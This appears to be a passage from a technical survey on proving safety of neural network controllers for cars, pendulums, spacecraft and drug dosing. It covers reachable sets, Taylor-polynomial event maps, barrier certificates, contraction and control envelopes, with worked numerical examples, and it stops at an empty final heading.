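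CLIPPER took 0.5 seconds for the cruise control and 79 seconds for the simple car. OvertPoly, an earlier tool that uses the same method of enclosing the plant, took more than an hour for the car, while CORA took 13 seconds. Akinwande and colleagues think wrapping is the likely reason CORA was faster. The reachable set rotates as the car's heading changes, and CLIPPER's axis-aligned boxes fit the rotated set poorly.

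### Meeting in the middle

A tool can also shorten the forward chain by working backwards from the end of the run. *The FABRIC Strategy for Verifying Neural Feedback Systems* (Akinwande, Katz and colleagues, 2026) divides the run into a forward part, which starts from X₀, and a shorter backward part.

To prove that the system avoids an unsafe region, FABRIC computes an enclosure of all states from which the system may enter the region during the backward part. The system avoids the region if the forward sets never touch it and the last forward set contains no states in the enclosure. Extra states in the enclosure are acceptable because they can only cause a false alarm.

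To prove that the system reaches a goal, FABRIC finds a set of states from which every run reaches the goal and checks that the last forward set lies inside it. The set can omit some states that lead to the goal, but it must not include any from which the system could miss it. FABRIC uses samples to propose a set, then computes a forward enclosure to prove that every run from the set reaches the goal. If the proof fails, it tries a smaller set.

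FABRIC's advantage over forward analysis alone depends on the problem. For the simple car, FABRIC used 47 forward steps and three backward ones. With the largest of three controllers, a single forward analysis settled both claims in 2,928 seconds, while FABRIC took 385 seconds for the goal and 409 for the unsafe region. FABRIC was more than seven times as fast on each claim, but the fairer comparison is for both claims together, where it was 3.7 times as fast. On TORA, the oscillating cart, forward analysis with the largest controller took 3.3 seconds for both claims and FABRIC took about 26. For a rotating rigid body with six state variables, FABRIC proved the avoidance claim about 1.7 times as fast as forward analysis but took up to twice as long for both claims together.

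### What a discrete-time certificate leaves out

The certificates from CLIPPER and FABRIC concern a discretised model, in which each new state is

xₖ₊₁ = xₖ + δ f(xₖ, uₖ).

This formula is called forward Euler integration. Xie and Alanwar use a more accurate formula, the fourth-order Runge–Kutta method, for their discrete-time proofs. DiffReach has separate modes for continuous and discrete time.

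| Tool | Command between updates | Moments covered |
|---|---|---|
| CORA, CROWN-Reach, JuliaReach (as used in the 2026 competition) | Constant | All |
| immrax (as used in the 2026 competition) | Changes continuously with the state | All |
| DiffReach, continuous mode | Constant | All |
| DiffReach, discrete mode | No motion between steps | Time steps of the given model |
| CLIPPER, FABRIC | No motion between steps | Time steps of the Euler model |

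Turning a discrete-time certificate into one about the continuous plant would take two additions, one of which has to account for the error in the discrete-time formula. In the cruise control problem, the car ahead brakes, and its deceleration approaches 2 metres per second squared. Ignoring air drag, after five seconds it is 20.5 metres behind where it would have been at constant speed. The Euler model with 0.1-second steps gives 20.0 metres, so it puts the car half a metre too far ahead and makes the gap look safer than it is.

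To correct for this, a tool has to enclose the difference between the formula and the exact motion over one step, for every state in the current set, and add this enclosure to the next set. For Euler integration the difference in each component is at most

(δ²/2) · max |x''|,

where the maximum has to cover all states that can occur during the step. Halving the step therefore cuts the error per step to about a quarter, but there are twice as many steps. With the Runge–Kutta formula, the error per step is proportional to δ⁵, and Xie and Alanwar consider it far smaller than the other errors in their calculations. With this addition, the certificate covers the real plant at the sampling instants.

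The other addition has to cover the motion in between. Suppose the car in its lane is 0.82 metres off centre and moving outwards at 0.3 metres per second, and the controller holds a turn rate of 0.04 radians per second towards the centre for half a second. The offset is then

y(t) = 0.82 + 0.3t − 0.6t².

It is 0.82 metres at both updates, within the limit of 0.85, but reaches 0.8575 metres halfway between them, so a wheel crosses the line. An enclosure of the whole time step, like the one for the pendulum, would include the value above the limit.

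The covering argument with a Lipschitz constant also works over time. If g provably changes by at most R per second, a margin of Rδ/2 at every update is enough to guarantee the constraint between updates. The car in the example would need a margin of 0.075 metres and has only 0.03.

CROWN-Reach needs its Picard enclosure and the remainder for the continuous motion to prove anything about the continuous plant. Akinwande and colleagues removed both when they compared it with CLIPPER on the Euler models, because a discrete model doesn't need them.

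### When the update rule changes the answer

Whether the inverted pendulum's angle reaches its permitted range in time depends on which of three models is used. CORA, CROWN-Reach and JuliaReach proved that it does when the controller holds each command for 0.05 seconds. Under the continuous feedback used in immrax, a run that starts at the largest permitted angle and speed reaches the range too late. Akinwande and colleagues found that the angle does not always reach the range in time in the Euler model either.

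The claim is sensitive because the angle may have to fall from 1.175 to 1 radian in ten control periods. A held command is on average half a period old, so while the pendulum swings back towards the upright, the controller responds to an angle that is slightly too large and a return speed that is slightly too low. It probably pushes harder or brakes later, and the pendulum arrives sooner than with continuous feedback. The Euler model tends to make the pendulum arrive later, because it moves the angle at the speed from the start of each step. For a pendulum that starts at rest and accelerates evenly, the model covers only 90% of the true distance in ten steps.

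Sasaki and colleagues say that continuous feedback also changed the outcome for the rotating rigid body. This is unclear from their results, because they list immrax's verdict as a refutation in the table but write in the text that the tool verified the claim.

Two claims about TORA also depend on the model. All four tools in the 2026 competition proved that the cart reaches a certain combination of position and speed within five seconds, but both claims are false in the Euler model. The cart swings on a spring, and its position and speed trace a circle, apart from a small effect of the rotating mass. An Euler step of 0.5 seconds multiplies the distance from the centre by √(1 + 0.5²) ≈ 1.118, so ten steps roughly triple it. The cart starts at a distance of about 0.88 and the goal lies between 0.6 and 0.92, so the real cart can swing into the goal while the Euler model spirals outwards past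 it.

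## Mapping starting states to outcomes with Taylor polynomials

Some requirements apply at an event instead of at a fixed time. *Certifying Guidance & Control Networks* (Origer, Izzo and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of an asteroid lander whose speed must be at most 15 metres per second when it is 1 km above the surface, in at least 95% of cases, even if its starting mass is off by up to 5%. The spacecraft reaches that altitude at a different time in every run, so a reachable set at one fixed time isn't enough to check the requirement.

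An event map is a function that takes a starting state and returns the state of the closed loop at the moment of an event, for example when a lander crosses a given altitude or comes closest to a target. The methods below approximate this function by a Taylor polynomial in the starting state.

### Solving for the moment of the event

A function e(x) that equals zero at the event defines it mathematically. For the lander, e is the altitude minus 1 km. For a closest approach, e is the rate at which the distance changes, which is zero when the distance is smallest. The computation has five steps:

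1. Insert the network into the plant's equations, which gives x' = f(x, N(x)).
2. Simulate one run from the nominal start, the centre of the starting region, and find the time at which e reaches zero.
3. Repeat the simulation with polynomials in place of numbers, a technique called differential algebra. The state becomes a polynomial in δ, the deviation from the nominal start, and in τ, the amount by which the event comes later than in the nominal run.
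4. Solve e = 0 for τ, which gives τ as a polynomial in δ.
5. Insert this polynomial into the one for the state, so that the result depends only on δ.

Step 1 assumes that the controller acts continuously, without sample-and-hold. The network also has to be smooth, which rules out ReLU neurons. Evans and Armellin use sine neurons, as do Origer and colleagues.

For example, let a car be 50 metres from a stop line, travelling at 20 + δ metres per second, and let its controller brake at a constant 3 metres per second squared. (A real network would vary the braking, which makes the polynomials longer but leaves the steps the same.) The nominal car reaches the line after 10/3 seconds, at 10 metres per second. At time 10/3 + τ, the remaining distance is

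−10τ − (10/3)δ − δτ + 1.5τ².

Setting this to zero and solving to second order gives τ = −δ/3 + 0.05δ². The speed at that moment is 10 + δ − 3τ, so the speed at the line is

10 + 2δ − 0.15δ² + …

For starting speeds from 19 to 21 metres per second, the second-order polynomial gives speeds of 7.85 to 11.85 at the line. The exact range is 7.81 to 11.87. At the fixed time of 10/3 seconds, the speeds range only from 9 to 11, because the slower cars haven't reached the line and the faster ones have passed it. Someone who checked only that time might wrongly conclude that every car crosses the line at less than 11.5 metres per second.

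A Taylor polynomial can give a value for an event that never happens. A car that starts below 17.3 metres per second stops before the line, so it has no speed there, but the fourth-order polynomial still gives 1.3 metres per second for a start at 17. The exact function has an infinite slope at 17.3, so its Taylor series around 20 converges only for starting speeds within 2.7 metres per second of 20.

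### Automatic domain splitting

A large starting region needs several polynomials, each with its own centre. *Propagation of Large Uncertainty Sets in Orbital Dynamics by Automatic Domain Splitting* (Wittig, Di Lizia and colleagues, 2015) introduced a way to divide the region during the simulation. The method relies on the Taylor error bound, which at order n shrinks with the (n+1)-th power of the region's width. Halving the width and expanding around the new centres divides this bound by 2ⁿ⁺¹, which is 32 at order 4 and 1,024 at order 9.

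The actual error can shrink by more or less than that. In the car example, the fourth-order polynomial is off by up to 0.0026 metres per second for starting speeds from 19 to 21. Using a separate polynomial for each half of this range reduces the largest error by a factor of about 15 for the slower cars and 85 for the faster ones. The error falls less in the slower half because it is closer to the speed at which cars no longer reach the line.

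A fixed grid of small pieces would waste most of the work. At the start of a run nothing has moved yet, so a single polynomial describes all states exactly, and it often stays accurate for a long time. The program therefore begins with one piece and checks it as the simulation proceeds:

1. Scale each starting variable so that it runs from −1 to 1.
2. For each order i up to n, add up the absolute values of all coefficients of that order. Call the sum Sᵢ.
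3. Fit an exponential curve A·exp(B·i) to the nonzero sums by least squares, and read off its value at order n + 1.
4. If this value exceeds a chosen tolerance, cut the piece in half.

For each variable, the program groups the polynomial's terms by their power of that variable, fits a curve to the sizes of the groups, and extrapolates it to estimate the error. It then cuts the variable with the largest estimated error, since that cut should help most. A variable that adds little error may never be cut.

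Wittig and colleagues tested the method on the asteroid Apophis, which will pass about 38,000 km from Earth in April 2029. The encounter greatly magnifies any uncertainty about the asteroid's orbit. By April 2035, a single ninth-order polynomial was wrong by up to 0.02 astronomical units, about three million kilometres. When splitting was allowed, the first split came in March 2034, and there were 2,497 pieces when the simulation ended in 2038. The program stopped following any piece that would have needed a thirteenth split. These pieces corresponded to the orbits that might bring Apophis close to Earth again in 2036 or 2037. The computation took 28 hours, about as long as 2,000 ordinary simulations.

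### Two spacecraft controllers

Evans and Armellin bound each polynomial from its coefficients to turn an event map into a verdict. All variables lie between −1 and 1, so a term with coefficient a lies between −|a| and |a|. The polynomial therefore differs from its constant term by at most the sum of the other coefficients' absolute values. For 10 + 2δ − 0.15δ², this gives a range of 7.85 to 12.15. The upper end is too high because δ² is never negative, so the last term can only lower the speed. The Bernstein form would give a tighter range, but the sum is quicker to compute, and splitting also tightens the range from the sum.

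The first of their two controllers steers a spacecraft to a rendezvous with a target in a neighbouring orbit. Its network has five hidden layers of 32 sine neurons, receives the position and velocity in a plane, and outputs a thrust direction. Evans and Armellin trained it on ten million states from time-optimal trajectories. The event is the closest approach, where closeness includes speed:

L = ½ (r²/5² + v²/0.01²).

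Here r is the distance to the target in metres and v is the relative speed in metres per second. A piece of the starting region counts as safe if the bound on L is at most 1. Arriving five metres away at 0.01 metres per second just meets this limit, as does arriving seven metres away at rest.

The starting region measured 110 by 300 metres. With fourth-order polynomials, the program divided it into 35 pieces and rejected five, all near one edge, where the bound on L reached 2.33. The accepted pieces cover 92.2% of the region's area. Many starts in the remaining 7.8% may still lead to a good rendezvous, so that figure isn't a failure rate. Evans and Armellin varied only the starting position, so the result doesn't cover even small errors in starting velocity.

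The second controller flies a spacecraft from Earth to Mars in about 1,114 days. Its network has five hidden layers of 64 sine neurons and takes position, velocity and mass as inputs. The event is entry into Mars's sphere of influence, 577,000 km from the planet, and the outcome is the spacecraft's speed relative to Mars at that point. Again, only the starting position varied, by up to 125,000 km either way in two directions and 25,000 km in the third.

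Evans and Armellin had no given speed limit, so they derived one from optimal guidance. They sampled 10,000 optimal trajectories, took the highest arrival speed, 296.25 metres per second, and added 10% to get a limit of about 326 metres per second. "Safe" therefore means that the network arrives at most 10% faster than the fastest sampled trajectory. Deriving the limit from samples does not make a proof that the speed stays below it any less valid.

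The program needed 478 pieces and rejected a large part of the region. Evans and Armellin report that even an infinitesimal deviation from the nominal start in two of the directions leads into an unsafe piece, and that the controller could therefore be called inadequate. But a start in an unsafe piece can still be safe, because the program rejects a whole piece if the bound is too high for any state in it. The nominal start is on the border between pieces because it lies at the centre of the region, where the first cut in each variable passes. Within a piece the arrival speed changes smoothly, so starts very close to the nominal one also meet the limit, unless the nominal run is itself at the limit. Smaller pieces would show how far from the nominal start the real violations begin.

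Evans and Armellin suggest retraining such a controller and assessing it again. In *Closing the gap*, Origer and Izzo (2024) retrain a network by computing how each weight affects the final state of the closed loop, then adjusting the weights to bring that state closer to the target. For an orbital transfer, this cut the final error by 99% on a single trajectory and by 70% on a batch of 500.

### Event transition tensors

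In *High-order expansion of neural ordinary differential equation flows*, Izzo, Origer and colleagues (2025) call the coefficients of an event map "event transition tensors". The first-order coefficients form a matrix that shows how strongly each outcome depends on each starting variable. The higher orders describe curvature and the combined effect of several variables. In the car example, the tensors are the 2 and the −0.15, apart from constant factors. Izzo and colleagues applied them to a predator–prey model with learned control, to networks that imitate optimal controllers, and to landings under the gravity of two bodies.

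Origer and colleagues had earlier tested the approach on three small networks, each with two hidden layers of 32 sine neurons. One steers a spacecraft through a 4.6-year transfer between orbits, one lands a spacecraft on the asteroid Psyche, and one flies a drone through a square gate. Psyche has an irregular shape, and no simple formula describes the surface 1 km above it, so the researchers trained another network, with 56 parameters, to output zero on that surface and nowhere else. They used this network as the event function e. For the drone, the event is crossing the plane of the gate, but the final analysis includes only runs that pass through the gate itself.

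An event map also gives statistics without further simulation. If δ is equally likely to take any value from −1 to 1, the average of δ² is 1/3, so the car's average speed at the line is 10 − 0.15/3 = 9.95 metres per second. The same approach gives the variance, which helps with requirements like the lander's 95%. These statistics depend on the assumed distribution and are only as accurate as the polynomial.

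To judge how far a polynomial can be trusted, Origer and colleagues estimate its radius of convergence. In one variable, this is the limit of |aₖ|^(−1/k) as the order k grows (or the smallest such limit, if there are several), where aₖ is the coefficient of order k. They note that a series cut off at a finite order gives only an approximate radius. For the car, the fourth-order coefficient of −0.0071 gives an estimate of 3.4 metres per second, but the true radius is 2.7. A car that starts at 17 metres per second would appear from this estimate to be well inside the radius, but it never reaches the line.

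Izzo and colleagues write in the published abstract that the tensors retain all the information necessary for "rigorous system analysis and certification". But in the paper, they check the accuracy of their maps with random simulations. They call a rigorous proof an open challenge and suggest Taylor models, which include a proven bound on the remainder, as a possible solution.

### Estimated and proven remainders

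Evans and Armellin widen their polynomial bounds by a remainder and describe the outcomes as rigorously constrained. However, they get this remainder by evaluating the splitting rule's exponential curve at order n + 1.

They give two reasons to trust the extrapolation. First, after enough splits, each piece lies within the radius of convergence, where the coefficients decay exponentially. Second, Sᵢ adds up absolute values, so it is an upper bound on the terms of order i, and they argue that the extrapolated value is therefore an upper bound too.

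The first reason holds for high orders, but it doesn't establish that the decay is already regular at order 4. *Single-Impulse Reachable Set in Arbitrary Dynamics Using Polynomials* (2025), which uses the same splitting method, calls the exponential decay an assumption. The second reason doesn't hold, because a least-squares curve passes between the data points, and the next value can lie above it. Even if the size of the terms of order n + 1 were known exactly, it would not include the terms of higher orders.

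This method can underestimate the error, as it does for the car. For starting speeds from 19 to 21, the sums S₀ to S₄ are 10, 2, 0.15, 0.03 and 0.007. Fitting a straight line to their logarithms, a common way to fit an exponential, gives an estimate of 0.0008 for order 5. The true coefficient is 0.0019, and the polynomial's largest error is 0.0026. The method would therefore give a lower bound of 7.812 metres per second on the speed at which the cars cross the line, but the slowest crosses at 7.810.

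Any sensible safety margin would cover an error that small, but we can't tell from the fit alone how large the error can be. For the car, the Taylor error bound proves that the error is at most about 0.015, which is nearly six times the true error.

Wittig and colleagues compared the actual error with the tolerance that triggers a split. They followed an orbit with seven tolerances and checked the polynomials against ordinary simulations at the centre, the corners and 100 random points of each piece. The largest error was between 22 and 96 times the tolerance. One reason is that a split during the simulation only rewrites the existing polynomial around two new centres. This slows the growth of later errors but doesn't remove the error already built up.

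Numerical integration adds another error. Evans and Armellin use a high-order Runge–Kutta method with adjustable time steps, which keeps this error small but gives no proven bound on it. The 92.2% figure is therefore an estimate, even though the analysis covers every starting position in the region. Proving it would require proven bounds on both the Taylor remainder and the integration error.

Misjudging the moment of closest approach does less harm in the rendezvous problem. L is smallest at that moment, so an error in the timing alone can only make the controller look worse than it is. In a collision-avoidance task, the same error could make a dangerous approach look safe.

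### Proving that the event happens

A proven event map also has to establish that every run reaches the event. Kapela, Wilczak and Zgliczyński (2021), in *Recent advances in rigorous computation of Poincaré maps*, describe how to do this for general differential equations. (A Poincaré map is an event map from one surface to another.) Their program encloses the states at all times and checks three conditions for the whole starting set:

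1. No run reaches the surface before some time t₁.
2. Between t₁ and a later time t₂, the event function e changes sign on every run.
3. During that interval, no run moves parallel to the surface at any moment, so e either rises throughout or falls throughout.

Together, these conditions prove that each run first reaches the surface between t₁ and t₂ and crosses it only once in that interval.

For the car with starting speeds from 19 to 21, t₁ = 3 and t₂ = 3.8 seconds work. After 3 seconds, every car is still at least 0.5 metres from the line, and after 3.8 seconds, every car is at least 0.5 metres past it. Between those times, every car's speed stays between 7.6 and 12 metres per second, so no car stops or turns back. This proves every car crosses the line at a speed in that range, which is only slightly wider than the true range. If the starting speeds went down to 17, the second check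 would fail, so the program would not return a speed for a car that never reaches the line.

The program then narrows the time interval with an interval version of Newton's method, which usually stops narrowing it further after two or three rounds. To enclose the state at the event, the program takes the enclosure at the interval's midpoint and adds the possible motion before and after that time, including a bound on the second-order term. The result is tighter than a single box around every state between t₁ and t₂.

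POLAR-Express and similar tools already carry proven remainders through both a network and its plant, so in principle they could supply the enclosures for these checks, but the computation could be a serious obstacle. *A mechanism for growth of topological entropy and global changes* (2025), a study of chaotic systems, used Kapela and colleagues' software and needed 36,316,641 boxes to prove that one event map exists throughout the region of interest. All its proofs together took about six hours on 360 parallel threads. Wittig and colleagues recall that an integrator with proven remainders, which also splits its sets, could follow Apophis only until shortly after the 2029 encounter. Their own program, which uses estimated errors, followed much of the starting region to 2038.

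## Proofs that hold for unlimited time

The competition's proof for the cruise control covers five seconds, but a driver may leave the system on for hours. Teuber, Mitsch and Platzer point out in *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic* (2024) that the safety of such a controller must not depend on how long the trip lasts. An hour has 36,000 control periods, which is usually far too many for reachable-set enclosures to stay tight.

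An invariant set lets a proof cover unlimited time. A set of states is invariant if no run that starts in it ever leaves it. If such a set contains every starting state and no state that violates the constraint, the constraint holds forever. The proof only has to show that runs can't cross the edge of the set, so it doesn't have to follow any run.

### An example with one state variable

Suppose the closed loop is x' = −x + N(x), where N is the network, and bound propagation gives the proven bounds −0.5 ≤ N(x) ≤ 0.5 for every x in [−1, 1]. At x = 1, the rate x' is at most −1 + 0.5 = −0.5, so the state moves left. At x = −1, it is at least 1 − 0.5 = 0.5, so the state moves right. A run that starts in [−1, 1] therefore never leaves. The proof uses only these bounds on N, so it holds regardless of the network's depth or how it was trained.

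Sample-and-hold doesn't affect this proof. As long as the state has stayed in [−1, 1], every command the network has issued lies in [−0.5, 0.5], so the flow at both ends of [−1, 1] still points inward even when the command being held is old.

Timing can matter when the range of commands is wider. Suppose N(x) = −1.2x, which ranges over [−1.2, 1.2]. With continuous feedback, [−1, 1] is still invariant, because x' = −2.2 at x = 1 and 2.2 at x = −1. But if the controller updates its command only every three seconds, a run that starts at 1 holds the command −1.2 for that period and ends at −1.09, outside the interval. The interval is invariant only for periods of up to about 2.4 seconds.

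### The three barrier conditions

With more state variables, the edge of the set is a curve or a surface, and a barrier certificate describes it with a function B of the state. Let X₀ be the set of starting states and Xᵤ the set of states that violate the constraint. The conditions are:

1. B(x) ≤ 0 for every x in X₀.
2. B(x) > 0 for every x in Xᵤ.
3. ∇B(x) · f(x, u) < 0 for every x with B(x) = 0 and every command u that can be in force there.

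The gradient ∇B lists the slopes of B in each state variable, so the product in condition 3 is the rate at which B changes along a run. A run starts with B at or below zero, by condition 1. Because the state moves continuously, B could only become positive by rising from zero, but condition 3 requires B to be falling whenever it equals zero. B therefore never becomes positive, and by condition 2 the run never enters Xᵤ. This argument applies at every instant, including between control updates.

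When a command is held between updates, u in condition 3 can be N(z) for any state z from which the plant can reach x within one control period δ. If the state moves at most R units per second, z lies within Rδ of x, so bounding the network's output over that neighbourhood is enough. In the one-variable example, B(x) = x² − 1 works because its rate of change, 2x(−x + u), is at most −1 at both ends for any u in [−0.5, 0.5].

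Lv and colleagues use a discrete-time version of condition 3, in which B(next state) ≤ λB(x) for some λ between 0 and 1. This version keeps B at or below zero only at the updates.

A Lyapunov function proves that a system settles at a target state. It is zero at the target, positive everywhere else, and falls along every run. Every set of states where it is below a fixed level is then invariant, so a Lyapunov function can also serve as a barrier.

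### Invariant sets with slanted sides

Upright boxes are rarely invariant for vehicles. Harapanahalli and Coogan (2026) explain why in *Certified Robust Invariant Polytope Training in Neural Controlled ODEs*, using a system whose command sets an acceleration. At the corner where position and speed are both at their maximum permitted values, the position is still increasing and no command can stop it instantly, so the system leaves the box. Adding a slanted side can cut off this corner.

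The same idea works for the car that drifted out of its lane. Let v = 30ψ be its sideways speed, so that y' = v and v' = 30u. Replace the controller with u = −(2y + 3v)/30, which responds to heading as well as offset and gives v' = −2y − 3v. Now consider the set where |y|, |v| and |y + v| are all at most 0.5, a half-size version of Harapanahalli and Coogan's example. It has six sides, and by symmetry three checks are enough:

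- On the side y = 0.5, the limit on y + v leaves only v ≤ 0, so y' ≤ 0.
- On the side v = 0.5, y lies between −0.5 and 0, so v' is at most 1 − 1.5 = −0.5.
- On the side y + v = 0.5, the sum changes at the rate v − 2y − 3v = −2(y + v) = −1.

No run can leave the set through any side. At one corner y' is exactly zero, and Nagumo's theorem covers that case. With continuous feedback, a car that starts in the set therefore stays within half a metre of the lane centre forever, and its command never exceeds the limit of 0.05 radians per second.

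For a neural controller, Harapanahalli and Coogan replace the exact formula with CROWN's linear bounds and compute one bound on the flow for each side of the set. During training, they penalize the network for every side where the bound allows outward motion. Once the bounds show that the flow points inward on all sides, the set is invariant.

They tested the method on a segway with three state variables, allowing each of 11 model parameters to be off by up to 2%. Training took 11 seconds after 139 seconds of setup, compared with 2,758 seconds for an earlier method that samples the edge of the set. However, the new set had only about a hundredth of the volume of the earlier method's set. The largest test, a platoon of 28 vehicles with 56 state variables, took about 25 minutes. This was feasible because the number of sides grows only in proportion to the number of vehicles. The proofs assume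 continuous feedback.

### Training a certificate

When nobody can guess a suitable shape, a second network can play the role of B. The usual procedure has four steps:

1. Train a candidate until the barrier conditions hold at a set of sampled states.
2. Search for states where a condition fails.
3. Add any such states to the training data and train again.
4. When the search finds no more, prove the conditions over the whole set with bound propagation, splitting the set where the bounds are too loose.

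Kong, Escobar and colleagues (2026), in *Training with Hard Constraints*, build the proof into the training. They study plants with random disturbances, where an absolute guarantee is often impossible. They look for a function V that is never negative, is at most 1 on the starting states, is at least β on the unsafe states, and falls on average everywhere outside the goal and the unsafe region. A run then reaches the goal before it enters the unsafe region with a probability of at least 1 − 1/β, because a function that falls on average has at most a 1/β chance of rising from 1 or less to β. A guarantee of 95% requires β = 20. The bound is proven and doesn't rely on samples.

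The program divides the state space into cells and bounds V and its average rate of change in each cell. The training loss adds up the worst violations these bounds allow, so a loss of zero proves all four conditions. The program regularly splits the cells with the largest violations and merges neighbouring cells that meet the conditions with some margin. The table gives average results for one family of random growth processes, each with a 95% guarantee.

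| State variables | Cells | Time |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 607 | 14 seconds |
| 3 | 7,319 | 11 minutes |
| 4 | 61,228 | 71 minutes |
| 5 | 342,208 | 32 hours |

Kong and colleagues also trained controllers together with their certificates. Training both took 23 hours for a three-variable model of NASA's XV-15 tilt-rotor aircraft, which had to change from near-hover to forward flight.

For ten state variables, Kong and colleagues sampled a million states and tuned only the last layer of V, which took 94 seconds. With a confidence of 1 − 10⁻⁹, a state drawn from the sampling distribution then violates the certificate's conditions with a probability of at most 0.013%. This doesn't limit how often the system fails. Kong and colleagues acknowledge that the bound on the success probability follows only if the conditions hold in the whole state space.

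### Certificates from recorded runs

Rickard, Abate and Margellos (2025), in *Continuous-time Data-driven Barrier Certificate Synthesis*, train a certificate B from a finite number of recorded runs, for systems whose equations are unknown. They let B rise along a run, but too slowly to get from its highest value on the starting states to its lowest value on the unsafe states within T seconds. The guarantee therefore covers only those T seconds.

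Because a recording contains only separate instants, they check the average slope of B between successive samples and require an extra margin

d = t̄ · M_f · (M_B L_f + M_f L_B).

Here t̄ is the longest time between samples, M_f and L_f are the largest magnitude and the Lipschitz constant of the plant's rate of change, and M_B and L_B are the same for B's gradient. Between samples the state moves by at most t̄M_f, and the slope of B along the trajectory changes by at most the factor in brackets per unit of distance. Sampling twice as often therefore halves the margin.

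On a jet engine model with two state variables, 1,000 runs gave 99% confidence that the certificate is valid for about 98.5% of new runs. An earlier method that aims to cover every run needed 257,149 samples on the same model. For a system with four variables, Rickard and colleagues calculate that even 10¹⁹ samples would give that earlier method practically no confidence. Their own method needed 100 runs, but its upper bound on the share of runs without a valid certificate was 21%. They estimated the Lipschitz constants for the jet engine, so the margin d is an estimated bound.

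### Contraction

A closed loop is contracting if, for some c > 0, the distance between any two runs after t seconds is at most e^(−ct) times their initial distance. If one planned run stays well clear of the constraint, every run that starts close enough to that run is also safe. Contraction is a stronger requirement than invariance. In the one-variable example, contraction requires the slope of N to be at most 1 − c everywhere, while invariance depends only on the range of N.

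With several variables, the result depends on how one measures distance. In *Learning Certified Neural Network Controllers Using Contraction and Interval Analysis*, Harapanahalli, Coogan and Davydov (2026) train one network as the controller and another to define the distance. Contraction then becomes a condition on an n-by-n matrix that varies with the state, and linear bound propagation gives an interval for each entry. With ten state variables, checking every combination of interval endpoints would mean checking 2¹⁰⁰ matrices, but a 1994 theorem reduces this to 2¹⁰, or 1,024.

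The method trained and certified a controller for a quadrotor with ten state variables in under 11 minutes. The certified region covers positions up to ten metres either way and speeds up to five metres per second along each axis, and roll and pitch angles up to 22.5 degrees.

The guarantee applies only while the runs and the shortest paths between them stay inside this region, which Harapanahalli and colleagues did not prove to be invariant. The simplest version of their condition covers starts within about 14% of the distance from the planned run to the edge of the region. The edge is never further away than the tilt limit of 0.39 radians, so the starting error can be at most 0.055 in the paper's units, or 5.5 centimetres if only the position is off. Calculating with the learned distance might cover more starts, but it requires searching for shortest paths. In simulations, runs from all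 over the region converged to the plan, although some left the region on the way.

### Repairing a certificate

When a new obstacle appears after deployment, the local repair by Lv and colleagues first adjusts only the last layer of the new piece of certificate by solving a linear program. If that fails, it also adjusts the controller near the obstacle. As a last resort, it retrains both the certificate and the controller there.

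A run could also leave the old region with a negative value of the old function and enter the new region with a positive value of the new function. To rule this out, the method encloses the states that cross between the regions and checks that the crossing satisfies the barrier condition in both directions.

Lv and colleagues report that repair was on average 17.3 times as fast as retraining from scratch, but retraining succeeded in only three cases, where the factors were about 3.5, 22 and 26. After five new obstacles, the controllers' average score on their original tasks had fallen by 16.2%. The first repair for the pendulum took more than 15 minutes, and a vehicle waiting that long for a repair might have to stop or avoid the area.

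### Control envelopes

Teuber and colleagues start from a proof that control engineers have already built, so they don't have to search for a certificate. The proof covers every controller that stays within a control envelope, which specifies the commands permitted in each state.

As a simplified example, suppose the car ahead drives at constant speed, the gap is p and the rear car closes it at speed w. With a maximum deceleration of b, it needs a gap of more than w²/(2b) to avoid a collision. If the controller acts at least every T seconds, it may choose an acceleration a as long as enough room remains afterwards:

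p − wT − aT²/2 > (w + aT)²/(2b).

With w = 10 metres per second, b = 5 metres per second squared and T = 0.1 seconds, accelerating at 2 metres per second squared requires a gap of more than 11.4 metres. Keeping the speed constant requires more than 11 metres, and full braking requires more than 10 metres.

The proof uses differential dynamic logic, a formal language for programs that contain differential equations. An engineer writes the controller and the plant as a loop and proves by induction that p > 0 after any number of repetitions. The induction step is to prove that if p > w²/(2b) holds before a repetition, it still holds afterwards. In the model, the plant may run for any time up to T before the next command, so the proof covers every instant between updates. The proof assistant KeYmaera X checks each step.

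The remaining step is to prove an open-loop claim about the network, that its command lies in the envelope for every state in the invariant set. Such claims usually contain squares and products, but most network verifiers accept only linear conditions. The tool by Teuber and colleagues approximates the nonlinear terms with linear pieces, runs an ordinary verifier, and tests any counterexample against the exact condition. The method is sound and complete for ReLU networks and polynomial conditions.

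The tool was applied to networks for vertical collision avoidance with six layers of 45 neurons, using an envelope from earlier work. The analysis covered eight cases, one for each previous piece of advice, all with an intruder in level flight. It left out the advice "clear of conflict". Two cases were proved safe in about 20 minutes each. In the other six, the tool took four to five hours to list between 5,259 and 49,428 regions of counterexamples. In one counterexample, the network first advises a climb and then reverses to a descent, which leads to a near-collision six seconds later. A less exhaustive search with climbing or descending intruders found counterexamples even for the two cases that were safe with level intruders.

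*Vancomycert* divides the work similarly for a controller that doses an antibiotic every 12 hours. If the concentration in the blood is c when the network chooses a dose, the peak contribution of that dose must be at most the safe limit minus c. This condition is linear in the dose, so the network verifier Marabou can check it. A proof in the proof assistant Rocq then extends the result to any number of doses. The contributions of earlier doses have already peaked and can only fall, so the total stays within the limit until the next dose. The formal theorem omits any drug left over from before the first dose, although the same argument would cover it. Rocq doesn't check Marabou's result, so an error in Marabou could invalidate the whole proof. The guarantee also doesn't cover whether the treatment works, since a network that gave almost no drug would satisfy it too.

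### Constraints built into the policy

Another approach gives the network a form that makes the proof easy. In *POLICEd RL*, Bouvier, Nagpal and Mehr (2024) take a constraint k·x ≤ d, where k is a fixed vector, and place a buffer of width r before the limit, covering values of k·x from d − r to d. They force the network to be affine (linear plus a constant) in the buffer. A run has to cross the buffer to violate the constraint, so it is enough to prove that k·x never increases inside it.

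Suppose an affine model of the plant predicts the rate of change of k·x in the buffer to within ε. Because the network is affine too, the predicted rate is greatest at one of the buffer's corners. If the true rate is at most −2ε at every corner, the predicted rate is at most −ε there and therefore throughout the buffer. The true rate is then at most zero throughout the buffer, so no run can cross it.

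The architecture guarantees only that the network is affine in the buffer, so training still has to produce a network that passes the test at the corners. Bouvier and colleagues demonstrated the method in simulation on an inverted pendulum and a robot arm with seven joints. They treat the plant as a black box and estimate ε numerically, so the guarantee depends on an estimated bound. In discrete time, the buffer must also be wide enough that the state cannot cross it in a single step.

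In practice, the command has to directly affect the rate of change of k·x. A limit on the car's heading in its lane meets this requirement, but a limit on its offset does not, because the offset changes at the rate 30ψ. A car in the buffer that points outwards therefore keeps moving outwards at first, whatever the network commands.

### When no certificate turns up

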